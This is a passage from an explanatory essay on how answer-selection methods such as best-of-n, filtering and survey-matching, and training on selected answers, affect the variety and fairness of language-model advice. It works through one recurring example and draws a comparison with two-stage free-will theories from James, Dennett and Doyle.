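Suppose the attributes are the safety of other road users and the father's liberty. One user sets her targets at 0.3 for safety and 0.9 for liberty. Another wants safety at any cost and sets 1 and 0. With invented ratings, the distances are:

| Kind of answer | Safety | Liberty | Distance for the first user | Distance for the second user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the keys | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
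| B: driving test | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| C: leave it to him | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| D: false report | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.05 |

The first user receives C, which best-of-n almost never returns. The second receives the false report, because it would stop the father from driving and neither attribute covers honesty. A profile can replace the scorer's ranking of acceptable answers, but the system still needs a filter to remove unacceptable ones.

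Adams and colleagues tested the rule on two datasets. One contains chatbot replies to moral questions, rated on six attributes such as care, liberty and authority. The other, HelpSteer2, has two answers to each prompt, rated on qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. The correct choice was the answer whose human ratings lay closest to the target. Averaged over 50 or 60 different targets, the accuracy of the rule and of a model that simply had the target described in its prompt was:

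| Model | Method | Moral questions | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | Target in the prompt | 55.1% | 52.0% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | Ratings and distance | 58.1% | 59.0% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Target in the prompt | 54.8% | 57.2% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Ratings and distance | 58.9% | 68.4% |

The new rule is better in every case. But 58.9% is a weak result for anyone who wants advice that reflects their moral outlook, since guessing between two answers is right half the time. Using a much larger model hardly improved the result.

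Ordinary reward models did about as well as random choice when averaged over all the targets. They return the same answer whatever the user's values are, so they suit some targets and fail the opposite ones. They did best when the target was an answer high on every attribute, which is the kind their training favours.

Under the rule, the ratings don't depend on the target profile, so the system can rate the candidates once and reuse the ratings for any of the possible targets, of which there were 117,649 on the moral questions. The selection can be fully repeatable for a given user and pool, and the variety comes from differences between users.

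The user still has to supply a profile, and few people could say whether their concern for liberty is 0.6 or 0.9. A system could guess the profile from a person's nationality or religion, but Sorensen and colleagues warn that relying on such broad attributes can lead to stereotyping. They add that somebody has to decide which attributes can be used for steering.

### Matching a population

Suppose a survey finds that 40% of families would take the keys, 35% would arrange a driving test and 25% would leave it to the father. A distributional system should return these answers in the same proportions.

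Picking the highest-scoring candidate cannot return answers in proportion to people's views, just as it could not preserve the 60/40 split between labellers. Even if a developer trained the generator to match the survey exactly, best-of-4 would return B 82% of the time, A 17% and C 0.4%. A different scorer would only change which answer dominates.

The accepted answers match the survey if the system accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to its share in the survey divided by its share in the generator's output. For the original generator, these ratios are 0.80 for A, 1.17 for B, 1.67 for C and 0 for D. Dividing by the largest gives acceptance probabilities of 0.48, 0.70, 1 and 0. The system accepts 60% of candidates on average, and C reaches 25% of users, more than under any of the earlier rules. A scorer could still choose the best wording within each kind of answer, but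 it would not affect the choice between kinds.

The developer needs the survey figures, and Sorensen and colleagues note that such data may not exist for many open-ended questions. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested whether a model can learn from existing surveys to match public opinion on new questions. Jo fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model, on part of a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center. On one of them, 54% of respondents called education spending a top priority, 34% called it important but not a top priority, and 12% wanted to give it a lower priority or none.

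Jo measured the gap between the model's probabilities and the public's by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move and how far it has to move along the scale of answers. The average distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards on questions the model hadn't seen. Adjusting the temperature to a single setting for all questions reduced it only to 0.17. Because temperature leaves the order of the probabilities unchanged, it can't correct a model that ranks a minority view first.

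Open-ended answers were much harder. On questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something people read besides books, training reduced the average distance only from 0.74 to 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a fifth of the new questions, the model still produced no answer that matched one people gave. Giving advice about a father is more like this task than like answering a multiple-choice survey.

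Training also had side effects. After training on the opinion questions, the model did worse on a general knowledge test. After training on *Family Feud*, it did better on that test, but it ended about a third of its short stories too early and told jokes without punchlines. Both results come from one small model, so larger models may behave differently. A selection rule that adjusts the proportions after generation would avoid these side effects because it leaves the generator unchanged.

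On general questions, VISPA also comes closer to human proportions than competing methods do. With LLaMA2-13B, its distance from the survey answers was 0.25, compared with 0.38 for Ethos and 0.56 for a method that combines several specially trained models. Choosing values rather than using random ones helped more here than it did for coverage. On the health questions, it reduced the distance for all six models.

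### Whose views count

"The population" can mean many groups, and a match with one can hide a mismatch with others. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In the first group, 80% of people prefer option A, and in the second, 20% do. A model reverses these rates, choosing A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second. Overall, it chooses A 50% of the time, as people do, but it is badly wrong about both groups.

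Wu and Bodhwani also surveyed 70 works on pluralism and related topics. Twenty-nine of them specified both a form of pluralism and a measured group of people as the reference, but none of these tested whether a system covers the range of views within a particular country or social group.

Developers face similar choices earlier, when they collect ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. They gave 27,375 ratings on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. When several people rated the same reply on the same quality, they disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

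Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models on the toxicity ratings, combining the raters' judgements in five ways. A larger reduction means less toxic output, as scored by GPT-4o-mini:

| How the ratings were combined | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

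They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting discards it. The figure for unanimous cases may also be low because that method leaves far fewer examples to learn from. But the amount of data can't explain everything, since the averaged ratings did nearly as well as the full set with only one number for each reply.

The experiment supports keeping dissenting ratings, but it doesn't show that the resulting models express a wider range of values, because all five methods had the same goal, lower toxicity.

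### Bad positions, small minorities and single decisions

Presenting a range of answers can make a bad one seem more credible than it is. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, an answer can count as reasonable just because many people agree with it, so a popular mistake could qualify unless the developer excludes it. They acknowledge the danger of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that current models do this poorly. If nearly every doctor would recommend a driving test, a list that gives A, B and C equal space would mislead the daughter even though all three are acceptable.

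Answering in proportion to people's views avoids giving every position equal space, but it can hide minority views from most users. If 2% of families held a carefully reasoned religious view about caring for parents, only one user in 50 would read it, and the others would have no sign that it existed. Exact matching also reproduces people's faults. If 5% of families would file a false report, a system that matched them exactly would recommend filing one to 5% of its users, as often as the unfiltered generator does. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the proportions to reasonable answers, which again requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable.

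Matching proportions has a more basic problem when the user wants advice. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating or studying a population, where the mix of answers matters. A daughter asking for advice about her father receives only one answer drawn from that mix, and the different answers other families receive don't make hers more suitable.

A range may not help her either if she has to decide by the weekend. Two people compared VISPA's summaries with those of Ethos on 100 health scenarios, and they preferred VISPA in 55%, Ethos in 15% and neither in 30%. They were asked which summary better reflected pluralistic values, so the result doesn't show whether either would help someone decide. Zheng and colleagues observe that, in a scenario about removing a tumour, Ethos listed ethical frameworks side by side, while VISPA dealt directly with informed consent and the risks.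 A reply about the father could likewise recommend the driving test first and then explain when a family might reasonably take the keys or leave the choice to him.

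## Training on the selected answers

The selection rules described so far leave the generator unchanged. Developers can also fine-tune the generator on the selected answers so that it produces similar ones in a single draw. This avoids drawing a pool of answers for every user, but it builds the effect of selection into the model's weights, and a second round of selection can compound that effect.

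### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

For mathematics problems, *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) defines the basic method as drawing K solutions to each problem, keeping those with the correct final answer and fine-tuning on them. Without an answer key, developers can keep the highest-scoring candidate instead. Fine-tuning then makes the kept answers more probable by adjusting the weights to reduce the average of −ln p(y) over them.

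*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) trains a recommendation model on selected responses. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a program kept the first that met the format rules and put the right item at the top of its list. Only 32% of the prompts produced a usable response, which left 1,940 training examples. Prompts the model can already handle are therefore over-represented in the training data. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) makes the same point about hard problems, which may need many samples before one passes.

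What the generator learns depends on the selection rule. If it learned to perfectly imitate the filtered answers in the father's case, it would still give A (take the keys), B (the driving test) and C (leave it to him) in their original proportions. Applying the same filter again would change nothing, because every answer would already pass. If it learned from the answers selected by best-of-4, it would give mostly B and almost never C.

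In practice, fine-tuning can reduce the variety of a model's output more than the filter alone does. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes a model that writes programs for graphics processors. Fine-tuning it on programs that had passed the tests cut the entropy of its output to about a tenth, and the model tended to copy a few common templates. The developers then changed the filter to preserve more variety, because the next stage of training needed varied attempts.

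### Distilling best-of-n

Distillation trains a model to reproduce the output distribution of a more expensive system, in this case best-of-n. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, describe a version that Google used for its Gemma 1.1 models. It needs two copies of the generator, the model in training and an "anchor" that follows it slowly. Each step works as follows:

1. For each prompt, draw one answer from the model and two from the anchor, and score all three.
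2. Raise the probability of the anchor's higher-scoring answer, as in ordinary fine-tuning.
3. Give the model's own answer a reward of −ln 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both of the anchor's answers, and 0 otherwise. Subtract ln(model's probability / anchor's probability), and use the result to raise or lower the probability of that answer.
4. Move the anchor's weights slightly towards the model's (by 2% in the main comparison) and start again.

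Step 2 encourages the model to cover everything that best-of-2 returns, while step 3 concentrates it on what best-of-2 returns most often. Sessa and colleagues found that combining them worked better than either alone. (They also add a penalty that keeps the model near the anchor.)

Best-of-n in effect maximises the average logarithm of an answer's rank, and ln 16 makes the expected reward equal that logarithm for an answer of median rank. Such an answer scores below both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −(ln 16)/4 = ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

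Rewards based on rank heavily penalize acceptable answers that place third. At the start of training, the expected reward in the father's case is 0 for B, −0.25 for A, −1.77 for C and −2.50 for D, the false report. C's score of 0.7 is close to A's 0.8, but its reward is closer to D's than to A's.

In tests on Gemma 7B, the method gained more reward for a given KL divergence than standard reinforcement learning did.

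### What repetition does

Suppose a generator has learned to imitate its own best-of-4 output exactly. The probability that one of its answers scores no higher than y is then F(y)⁴, where F refers to the original generator. Applying best-of-4 to the trained model raises this to the fourth power again:

(F(y)⁴)⁴ = F(y)¹⁶

The same holds for F⁻, so the result is exactly best-of-16 from the original generator. Sessa and colleagues use the general version of this identity to reach large values of n with little compute. For example, ten rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024.

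| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n | Effective number | C returned | D with a faulty scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.13 | 15% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.75 | 0.16% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.02 | almost 0 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 64 | 1.00 | almost 0 | 27% |
| 4 | 256 | 1.00 | almost 0 | 72% |

The last column again assumes that the scorer overrates one false report in ten, while the other columns assume an accurate scorer. A developer who never draws more than four candidates can therefore still over-optimise as much as with best-of-256. The effect is the same whether the last round is training or decoding, so a team that fine-tunes on best-of-4 answers and then serves the model with best-of-4 gives its users best-of-16.

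Softer selection only delays this. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop that can arise without anyone planning it. An image generator offers four pictures, a user picks one, and the chosen pictures end up in the training data of later models. The paper assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model extended to several options, which is the soft rule with λ = 1. With large pools, t rounds have the same effect as one use of the soft rule with λ = 1/t. In the father's case, ten rounds would give 59% for B and 4% for C, as the soft rule does at λ = 0.1. After 50 rounds, B would have 99%.

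Ferbach and colleagues prove that the distribution converges to the original one restricted to the highest-scoring answers. Answers that tie for the highest score all survive in their original proportions. If a coarse judge gave A, B and C the same score, the effective number would therefore stay at 2.70 through any number of rounds. An acceptable answer is eliminated in the long run only if it scores below the highest-scoring answer, but any difference is enough.

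These results assume that the model imitates its training data exactly, that the scorer stays the same and that no other data is added. Real training sets are finite, and a set of 1,000 best-of-4 answers to the father's question has a 20% chance of containing no C. The identity also applies to each prompt separately. A prompt that first appears in the second round has been through selection only once, although training on similar prompts may already have affected the model's answers to it.

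Fresh data can stop the decline. Suppose half of each round's training data were filtered answers from the original generator and half were best-of-4 answers from the latest model. The distribution would settle at B 65%, A 27% and C 8%, with an effective number of 2.3, which is more varied than after a single round of best-of-4 without the mixture. In *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024), the model after each round is a weighted mixture of the best-of-n distribution, the current model and the original one. The paper proves that, with suitable weights, the process converges to a compromise between winning comparisons and staying close to the original.

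A changing scorer makes the outcome harder to predict. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users' preferences gradually change as they see a model's output. When the model trains only on answers that users selected, one answer eventually dominates, and an early advantage determines which one. With enough reference data, the system reaches the same equilibrium wherever it starts. If families came to see the driving test as the normal answer because the system kept recommending it, their approval would be poor evidence that it was the right default.

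### Where post-training loses variety

Commercial models have usually gone through several kinds of training before a developer adds a reranker. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a study from April 2026, measured the loss of diversity at each stage using 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3, whose developers publish a checkpoint after every stage. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured vocabulary, embedding distance, contradictions between answers and an effective number of answers.

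Two of the model's lines, Think and Instruct, go through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. A third line, RL-Zero, applies only reinforcement learning to the base model. The table shows changes in average embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's:

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
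|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think's fine-tuning data came from only two teacher models, which the researchers suspect is why it lost so much variety at that stage. Instruct was fine-tuned from Think on data from more sources and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety, which suggests that broader data can partly reverse the loss. DPO then removed much of what Instruct had regained. The study compares models from only one family and didn't vary the data separately from other factors, so it can't establish the cause.

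The answers lost variety in meaning more than in wording. The effective number of answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while vocabulary stayed as varied or became more varied. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, Think's embedding distance fell by 78%, one of the steepest declines in the study. Its answers there still often contradicted one another, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they took different positions or were incoherent.

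Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the decline remained when the researchers counted only correct programs. The share remaining was 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions. Doing the same calculation for the father's question would require first deciding which answers are acceptable. The training also made the models much more accurate. Think answered 93% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model. RL-Zero kept its variety but was much less accurate.

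Fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model's answers less varied, as Skobelev and colleagues showed in September 2026. They used two artificial languages so that they knew exactly how varied the output should be, and trained 100 small models at each of 100 dataset sizes. Some models came out too uniform and others too varied, because an imperfect fit can err in either direction. For example, if the data splits 90/10 between two answers, two answers drawn at random match 82% of the time. They would match 96% of the time if drawn from a model that learned a 98/2 split, and 58% of the time if drawn from one that learned 70/30.

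They also prove that the error in this agreement rate is at most

√KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the distribution the training data came from and q is the model's. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, the two rates can differ by at most 0.1. In their tests on human-written programs, more data moved models towards the human level of variety from both sides.

The two studies are compatible because a model that fits its training data well reproduces whatever variety the data has. Skobelev and colleagues used answers from many people, while Think learned from two teachers. In the father's case, a model that perfectly fit the best-of-4 output would reproduce its lack of variety too.

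### Rewarding variety during training

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a training method that makes variety part of the reward. DARLING samples eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier trained on human labels identifies which of them mean the same thing. An answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

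In the pool A, C, A, D, each A differs from two of the other three answers, so its reward is 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53. C differs from all three, so it gets its full score of 0.7, the highest reward in the pool. D also differs from all three, but its reward is only 0.1 because its score is 0.1. A false report that differed from the other answers and was wrongly scored 1.0 would get a reward of 1.0, so the method still depends on the scorer giving bad answers low scores.

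Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 user prompts and compared DARLING with reinforcement learning on quality alone. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the number of distinct answers from NoveltyBench, a test of variety:

| Model | Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 5.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | Quality only | 48.7% | 2.1 |
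| 8 billion parameters | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.5 |
| 70 billion parameters | None | 44.6% | 3.0 |
| 70 billion parameters | Quality only | 73.3% | 2.3 |
| 70 billion parameters | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.3 |

DARLING did better on both measures at both sizes. Li and colleagues think that rewarding variety made the models explore more during training and so find better answers. The original 70-billion-parameter model gave Amazon all four times it was prompted for one shop that sells leather wallets, while the trained model output Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

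*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), from September, makes the variety optional. Its method, MoDA, adds an instruction such as "You are role 3" to the prompt and trains the model to answer differently in each of six roles. An answer earns a bonus for its distance from the nearest of the other five, but only if its quality score passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. Without a role in the prompt, the model gives its standard answer. The researchers also retrained earlier methods for comparison, including DivPO, which teaches a model to prefer rare good answers to common poor ones. The results for Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off were:

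| Method | Embedding distance | Effective number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.13 | 1.8 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, original recipe | 0.19 | 2.2 | 62.7% |
| DivPO | 0.27 | 2.9 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.48 | 4.4 | 73.2% |

The first two columns of figures describe answers to open-ended requests that the models hadn't seen in training. The accuracy comes from seven general benchmarks in standard mode, so the table doesn't show whether the varied answers were good. On NoveltyBench, which scored the varied answers directly, quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47. With reasoning turned on, variety increased far more, but quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39. MoDA added little variety when the task was to propose a scientific paper.

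Both methods reward any kind of difference between answers, and both depend on a similarity measure that may not distinguish answers that give opposite advice in similar words. The tests mainly covered creative writing, brainstorming and general requests, so they offer little evidence about moral advice.

### What a later reranker can recover

A developer who finds best-of-4 too narrow can immediately restore the original distribution by setting n to 1 or switching to a filter. Once the generator has been trained on best-of-4 answers, changing these settings has much less effect. A filter would then remove almost nothing and leave C as rare as before.

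A better scorer can't make up for the loss either. If the developer decided that the father's freedom deserved more weight and installed a scorer that ranked C first, best-of-4 would return C 48% of the time with the original generator but only 0.6% of the time with the trained one. The rule that matches a survey would still work in principle, but it would need an average of 157 candidates for each answer instead of 1.7. Raising the temperature to 2 would bring C back to only about 3%, if each kind of answer behaved like a single token.

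Measurements on Olmo 3 show the same effect on tasks with right answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. Think had less room to improve, but its correct answers were also nearly identical. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%). Turning off Think's reasoning didn't restore the variety, and it lowered accuracy on most tasks.

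A developer who keeps the original weights can return to them, but customers who rent a model usually can't, and they may not know how selection was used in its training. Retraining on broader data can restore some variety, as it did for Instruct, but someone has to supply the answers that the generator no longer writes.

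## Does chance followed by choice reconcile novelty with predictability?

The hope that random drawing and fixed selection can produce answers that are both inventive and reliable rests on a short argument:

1. Chance supplies options that nobody planned.
2. Fixed values decide among those options.
3. The result can therefore be new and still be in character.

Philosophers developed this argument long before language models, in the debate about whether people have free will. If earlier causes fix everything a person does, it seems she could never have acted otherwise, but if her actions happen by chance, they hardly seem to be hers. An account in which chance comes first and choice second might avoid both problems. The philosophers were writing about human beings, and decoding resembles their account only in structure, so the comparison implies nothing about whether a language model has free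 will.

### From James to Doyle

William James (1884), in *The Dilemma of Determinism*, defended the idea of chance, by which he meant only that the earlier state of the world doesn't guarantee the outcome. He asked his Harvard audience to imagine that he walks home along Divinity Avenue, that the universe then goes back ten minutes, and that with everything else the same he now takes Oxford Street. An observer couldn't tell which walk was rational and which was an accident. Anyone can run a similar experiment on a language model by sending the same prompt twice, and run-to-run agreement measures how often both runs give the same result.

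Doyle (2010), in *Jamesian Free Will, the Two-Stage Model of William James*, credits James with the first two-stage model. On this reading, chance presents the two streets and the will then picks one. In the lecture itself, however, James calls the choice a matter of chance too. An essay he published in 1880 is closer to generate-and-rerank. In it, he claims that new ideas start as random images and fancies, both good and absurd, and that the environment then keeps or rejects them as it does variations in animals. On this view, discovery requires many guesses and a readiness to drop those that experience contradicts. But the outside world selects among the ideas, rather than the thinker's values.

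Daniel Dennett's *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978) gave a full version with both stages inside one person. (Libertarians here are people who believe that we have free will and that determinism would rule it out.) Dennett begins with a person who answers easy questions such as "Do fish swim?" while a radioactive randomiser determines whether she has to use hand buttons or foot pedals. No physicist could predict whether her finger or her foot will move, but everybody can predict that she will answer yes. He concedes that this puts chance in an irrelevant place. A libertarian would not be reassured to learn that a murderer's decision was fixed and only the style of the blow was left to chance. Sampling that varies only the phrasing of "take the keys" also puts chance in an irrelevant place.

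Dennett therefore moves chance earlier, before the decision. Something in a person produces considerations, partly at random, and she then weighs the ones that seem relevant. His example is Jones, who has to choose between jobs at Chicago and Swarthmore. Six considerations occur to her, and based on these she accepts Swarthmore by phone. Afterward a seventh occurs to her, which would have led her to choose Chicago. If it is partly undetermined which considerations come to mind, even someone who knew all her beliefs and desires could not have predicted her choice, though she would have had an intelligible reason for either one.

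Several of Dennett's arguments for the model also apply to decoding. The model suits decisions made under time pressure, when nobody can examine every option. Moral education can make some considerations more likely without fixing which ones occur, much as fine-tuning shifts a generator's probabilities. Stopping deliberation is also a real choice, and people accept responsibility for it knowing that they could have continued. In a best-of-n system, the developer makes that choice for every user by setting n.

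He also has a reservation, which he calls embarrassing, that the model doesn't need real indeterminism. A computer's random number generator is deterministic, but it would work just as well if its output had no pattern. Samplers for language models ordinarily use such generators, and they produce the same candidates again when the starting number, software and hardware are the same. The design only requires that nobody chose the options, even if physics determined them.

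Jones has the advantage of weighing her considerations together, while a reward model usually scores finished answers one at a time. If one candidate mentions the father's two recent accidents and another mentions that the nearest shop is five miles away, best-of-n can't combine the two facts. Systems that merge several drafts into one reply, as VISPA does, are closer to what Dennett describes.

*The Two-Stage Model to the Problem of Free Will* (Doyle, 2013) is the most explicit that chance has to stop before the choice is made. In its model, noise in the brain generates possibilities, and a second process evaluates them according to the person's character and values. Doyle calls this second process "adequately determined", meaning that the remaining randomness averages out and has no practical effect. If none of the options is good enough, the person can think again and generate more. Someone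 who knew her past actions and the options she had just generated could in principle predict her decision. Best-of-n with a fixed scorer fits this description well. An auditor who has the stored candidates can recompute which one was selected, though nobody could have predicted the answer before sampling.

### The luck objection

Critics reply that the model only moves the chance to an earlier point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* gives the general objection that if prior events cause an action without determining it, then whether the action happens is simply luck. In the two-stage version, the luck is in what comes to mind. Jones evaluated her options well, but her career depended on whether she had a seventh thought before or after a phone call.

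Doyle collects and answers the objections in *Objections to Two-Stage Models*, on his website Information Philosopher. Alfred Mele, who proposed a model of this kind, later compared its first stage to a roulette wheel in the head. Randolph Clarke objects that a person can no longer do otherwise once she has made her judgement, and that what made the difference was a thought occurring to her, which is not something she did. Robert Kane accepts the model for practical deliberation but thinks some moral decisions must stay open until the moment of choice.

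Doyle replies to Clarke that one should look at the whole process of deliberation rather than its last instant. When deliberation starts, the person could still end up choosing otherwise. Doyle answers the complaint that nobody controls which thoughts arise by saying that the person can stop generating options or ask for more. Doyle also wants to treat luck as a problem about moral responsibility rather than free will.

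These replies may show that the choice belongs to Jones, but they don't make it depend any less on luck. Thinking again helps when the available options look bad, but Jones had no reason to do so because Swarthmore already looked good.

The same thing happens in decoding. In the father's case, 24% of pools of four contain no B (the driving test), and the user then almost always receives A (take the keys). A rule that draws more candidates only when the best score is poor wouldn't help her, because A's score of 0.8 is too high to trigger it. Drawing 16 candidates every time reduces the share of pools without a B to 0.3%, but then nearly everyone gets B. The luck in the objection is the same quantity as the variety between runs, so a developer can't remove the luck and keep the variety.

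For a machine, we can ask whether this luck is objectionable without settling whether the system could have done otherwise, because the people who built and run it are responsible for its answers. The question is whether they can justify letting a random draw determine which advice a family gets.

### What chance can supply

The premise about chance is true in the weak sense that nobody at the company wrote or approved the particular answer a user receives. But random sampling can only produce answers to which the generator already gives some probability. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand needs 693 draws to have an even chance of appearing, and one with a probability of one in a million needs about 693,000. Earlier sections described how narrow the usual range of answers can be, and how training on selected answers narrows it further.

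Randomness isn't the best way to cover a range either. Edwards, in *Doyle's Two-Stage Approach to Free Will* (2023), points out that people associate freedom with both a wide range of options and unpredictability, and that these require different methods. A systematic search covers the range best, while an unpredictable process will usually miss part of it. Asking a model for five different suggestions in one reply is a small step towards systematic search, and with greedy decoding it involves no chance. The list may still contain something that its reader, or even the developer, would never have thought of.

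An unplanned option also has to get past the scorer. Take the earlier idea of selling the car and opening a taxi account, which the generator writes once in 200 answers. Best-of-n favoured it because the scorer gave it 1.0. Suppose instead that the scorer has learned from comparisons containing nothing similar and gives it 0.75, between C (leave it to him) and A. The idea then wins only if the pool contains no A and no B:

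0.200⁴ − 0.195⁴ = 0.00015

That is about one answer in 6,500, so a good new idea is 32 times rarer after selection than under plain sampling. Dennett quotes the poet Paul Valéry, who thought genius owed much less to making up combinations than to seeing the value in one of them. On these numbers he was right about decoding, because a larger pool helps a new idea only if the scorer can detect that it is good.

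### Whose values decide

The premise about fixed values is appealing largely because of cases in which candidates are tested against the world. In Edwards's example, the body makes about a billion new B lymphocytes a day, each with its own antibody, because no cell can build an antibody by copying the shape of a microbe. Cells whose antibody happens to bind to a microbe then multiply. Experiments similarly test the scientific guesses in James's essay, and a program can be run to see whether it passes its tests. But a reward model that scores advice about an elderly father only predicts which answer labellers would have preferred. If the prediction is wrong, or the labellers were unusual, nothing in the selection step corrects for that.

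A single score also settles conflicts between values before any candidate exists. Suppose the scorer combines the safety and liberty ratings invented for the section on returning several answers into a weighted average, and a filter has already removed D, the false report. The result depends on the weights:

| Weight on safety | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Returned if the pool holds all three |
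|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | B |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.41 | A |

Reasonable people could defend any of these weights. Once someone fixes one, every family whose pool contains all three answers gets the same trade-off between safety and liberty, and no step weighs that family's reasons. In a learned reward model, nobody sets the weight openly. It comes from the labellers' choices and the base model, so it is harder to find and dispute.

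In Kane's best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley and has good reasons both to help and to go on. Kane holds that she can take responsibility for either choice, even if chance tips the balance, because she had her own reasons for each. Doyle adds that she might think of something better, such as phoning for help on the way. In both accounts, her reasons still conflict when she decides. Best-of-n loses that conflict because it reduces the competing reasons to a difference between two scores before it selects an answer.

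A filter is closer to Kane's picture, since it lets several defensible answers through and leaves the choice among them to chance. This puts the random choice after the evaluation, where Dennett thought it would be insane to want one unless the person is indifferent between the options, as with identical cans of soup. But A and C differ in whether the father keeps his car, and people who accept one may strongly reject the other. A developer who draws at random among acceptable answers is treating a moral disagreement as a tie. That may be the fairest approach, but it is still a position about values.

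A person acts "in character" when she acts in keeping with her own character. Edwards asks who does the choosing in a two-stage mind, and finds the question hard. It is easier to answer for a decoding system, whose choices follow the values of whoever trained the scorer, set the threshold or decided how to combine the ratings. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that one can't say whether an AI system is aligned without saying for whom, how well and with what trade-offs. A system can have almost perfect performance and transparency and still be misaligned because it serves one group to the detriment of others.

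LaCroix counts people who never use the system among those it affects. In the father's case, the daughter writes the prompt, but he may lose his independence and other road users may be killed. None of them has a say in the weights. Information is also uneven, since the daughter sees one answer and not the rejected drafts. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance, which includes ways for affected communities to contest how developers set objectives and evaluate systems. For a reranker, that would at least mean publishing the threshold and what the scorer rewards. A better selection formula can't replace governance, because any formula takes somebody's values as an input.

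### New, but predictable in what sense?

The argument's conclusion conflates two things a developer might want to predict. The first is the exact answer. Variety and run-to-run agreement can't both be high, because the effective number of answers is, by one measure, the inverse of that agreement. If two runs agree at least 90% of the time, the effective number of answers can't exceed about 1.11. Two runs of a system as varied as three equally common answers will agree only a third of the time. This follows from the definitions, so changing the scorer or the order of the stages can't alter it.

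The other is whether the answer will lie within certain bounds, and here the argument succeeds. The probability of an acceptable answer depends only on the total share of A, B and C, not on how that share is divided. With an accurate filter, someone betting on the exact kind of answer would do best to name A every time and would win 53% of her bets, but she would always win if she bet only that the answer would be acceptable. A developer can also explain each answer afterwards from the stored pool and scores, which is roughly what Dennett meant by saying that Jones's choice would be intelligible either way.

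Even the bounds become less certain as answers become more novel. A scorer's training comparisons provide the most evidence about answers that resemble them, and a really new answer resembles them least. The taxi account and the overrated false report showed that score and rarity alone can't separate a good new idea from a bad one. The design can therefore offer a varied mix of familiar answers with good assurance, but kinds of answer that nobody has assessed need a further check.

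### Opposite advice and uniform advice

Variety, which has so far counted as a benefit, can also give people in the same situation opposite advice. Suppose two women have fathers of the same age, with the same eyesight and accident record. One is told to take her father's car keys, and the other is told to leave the decision to him. Two such users receive these opposite answers 17% of the time with the filter, but only about once in 1,300 pairs with best-of-4.

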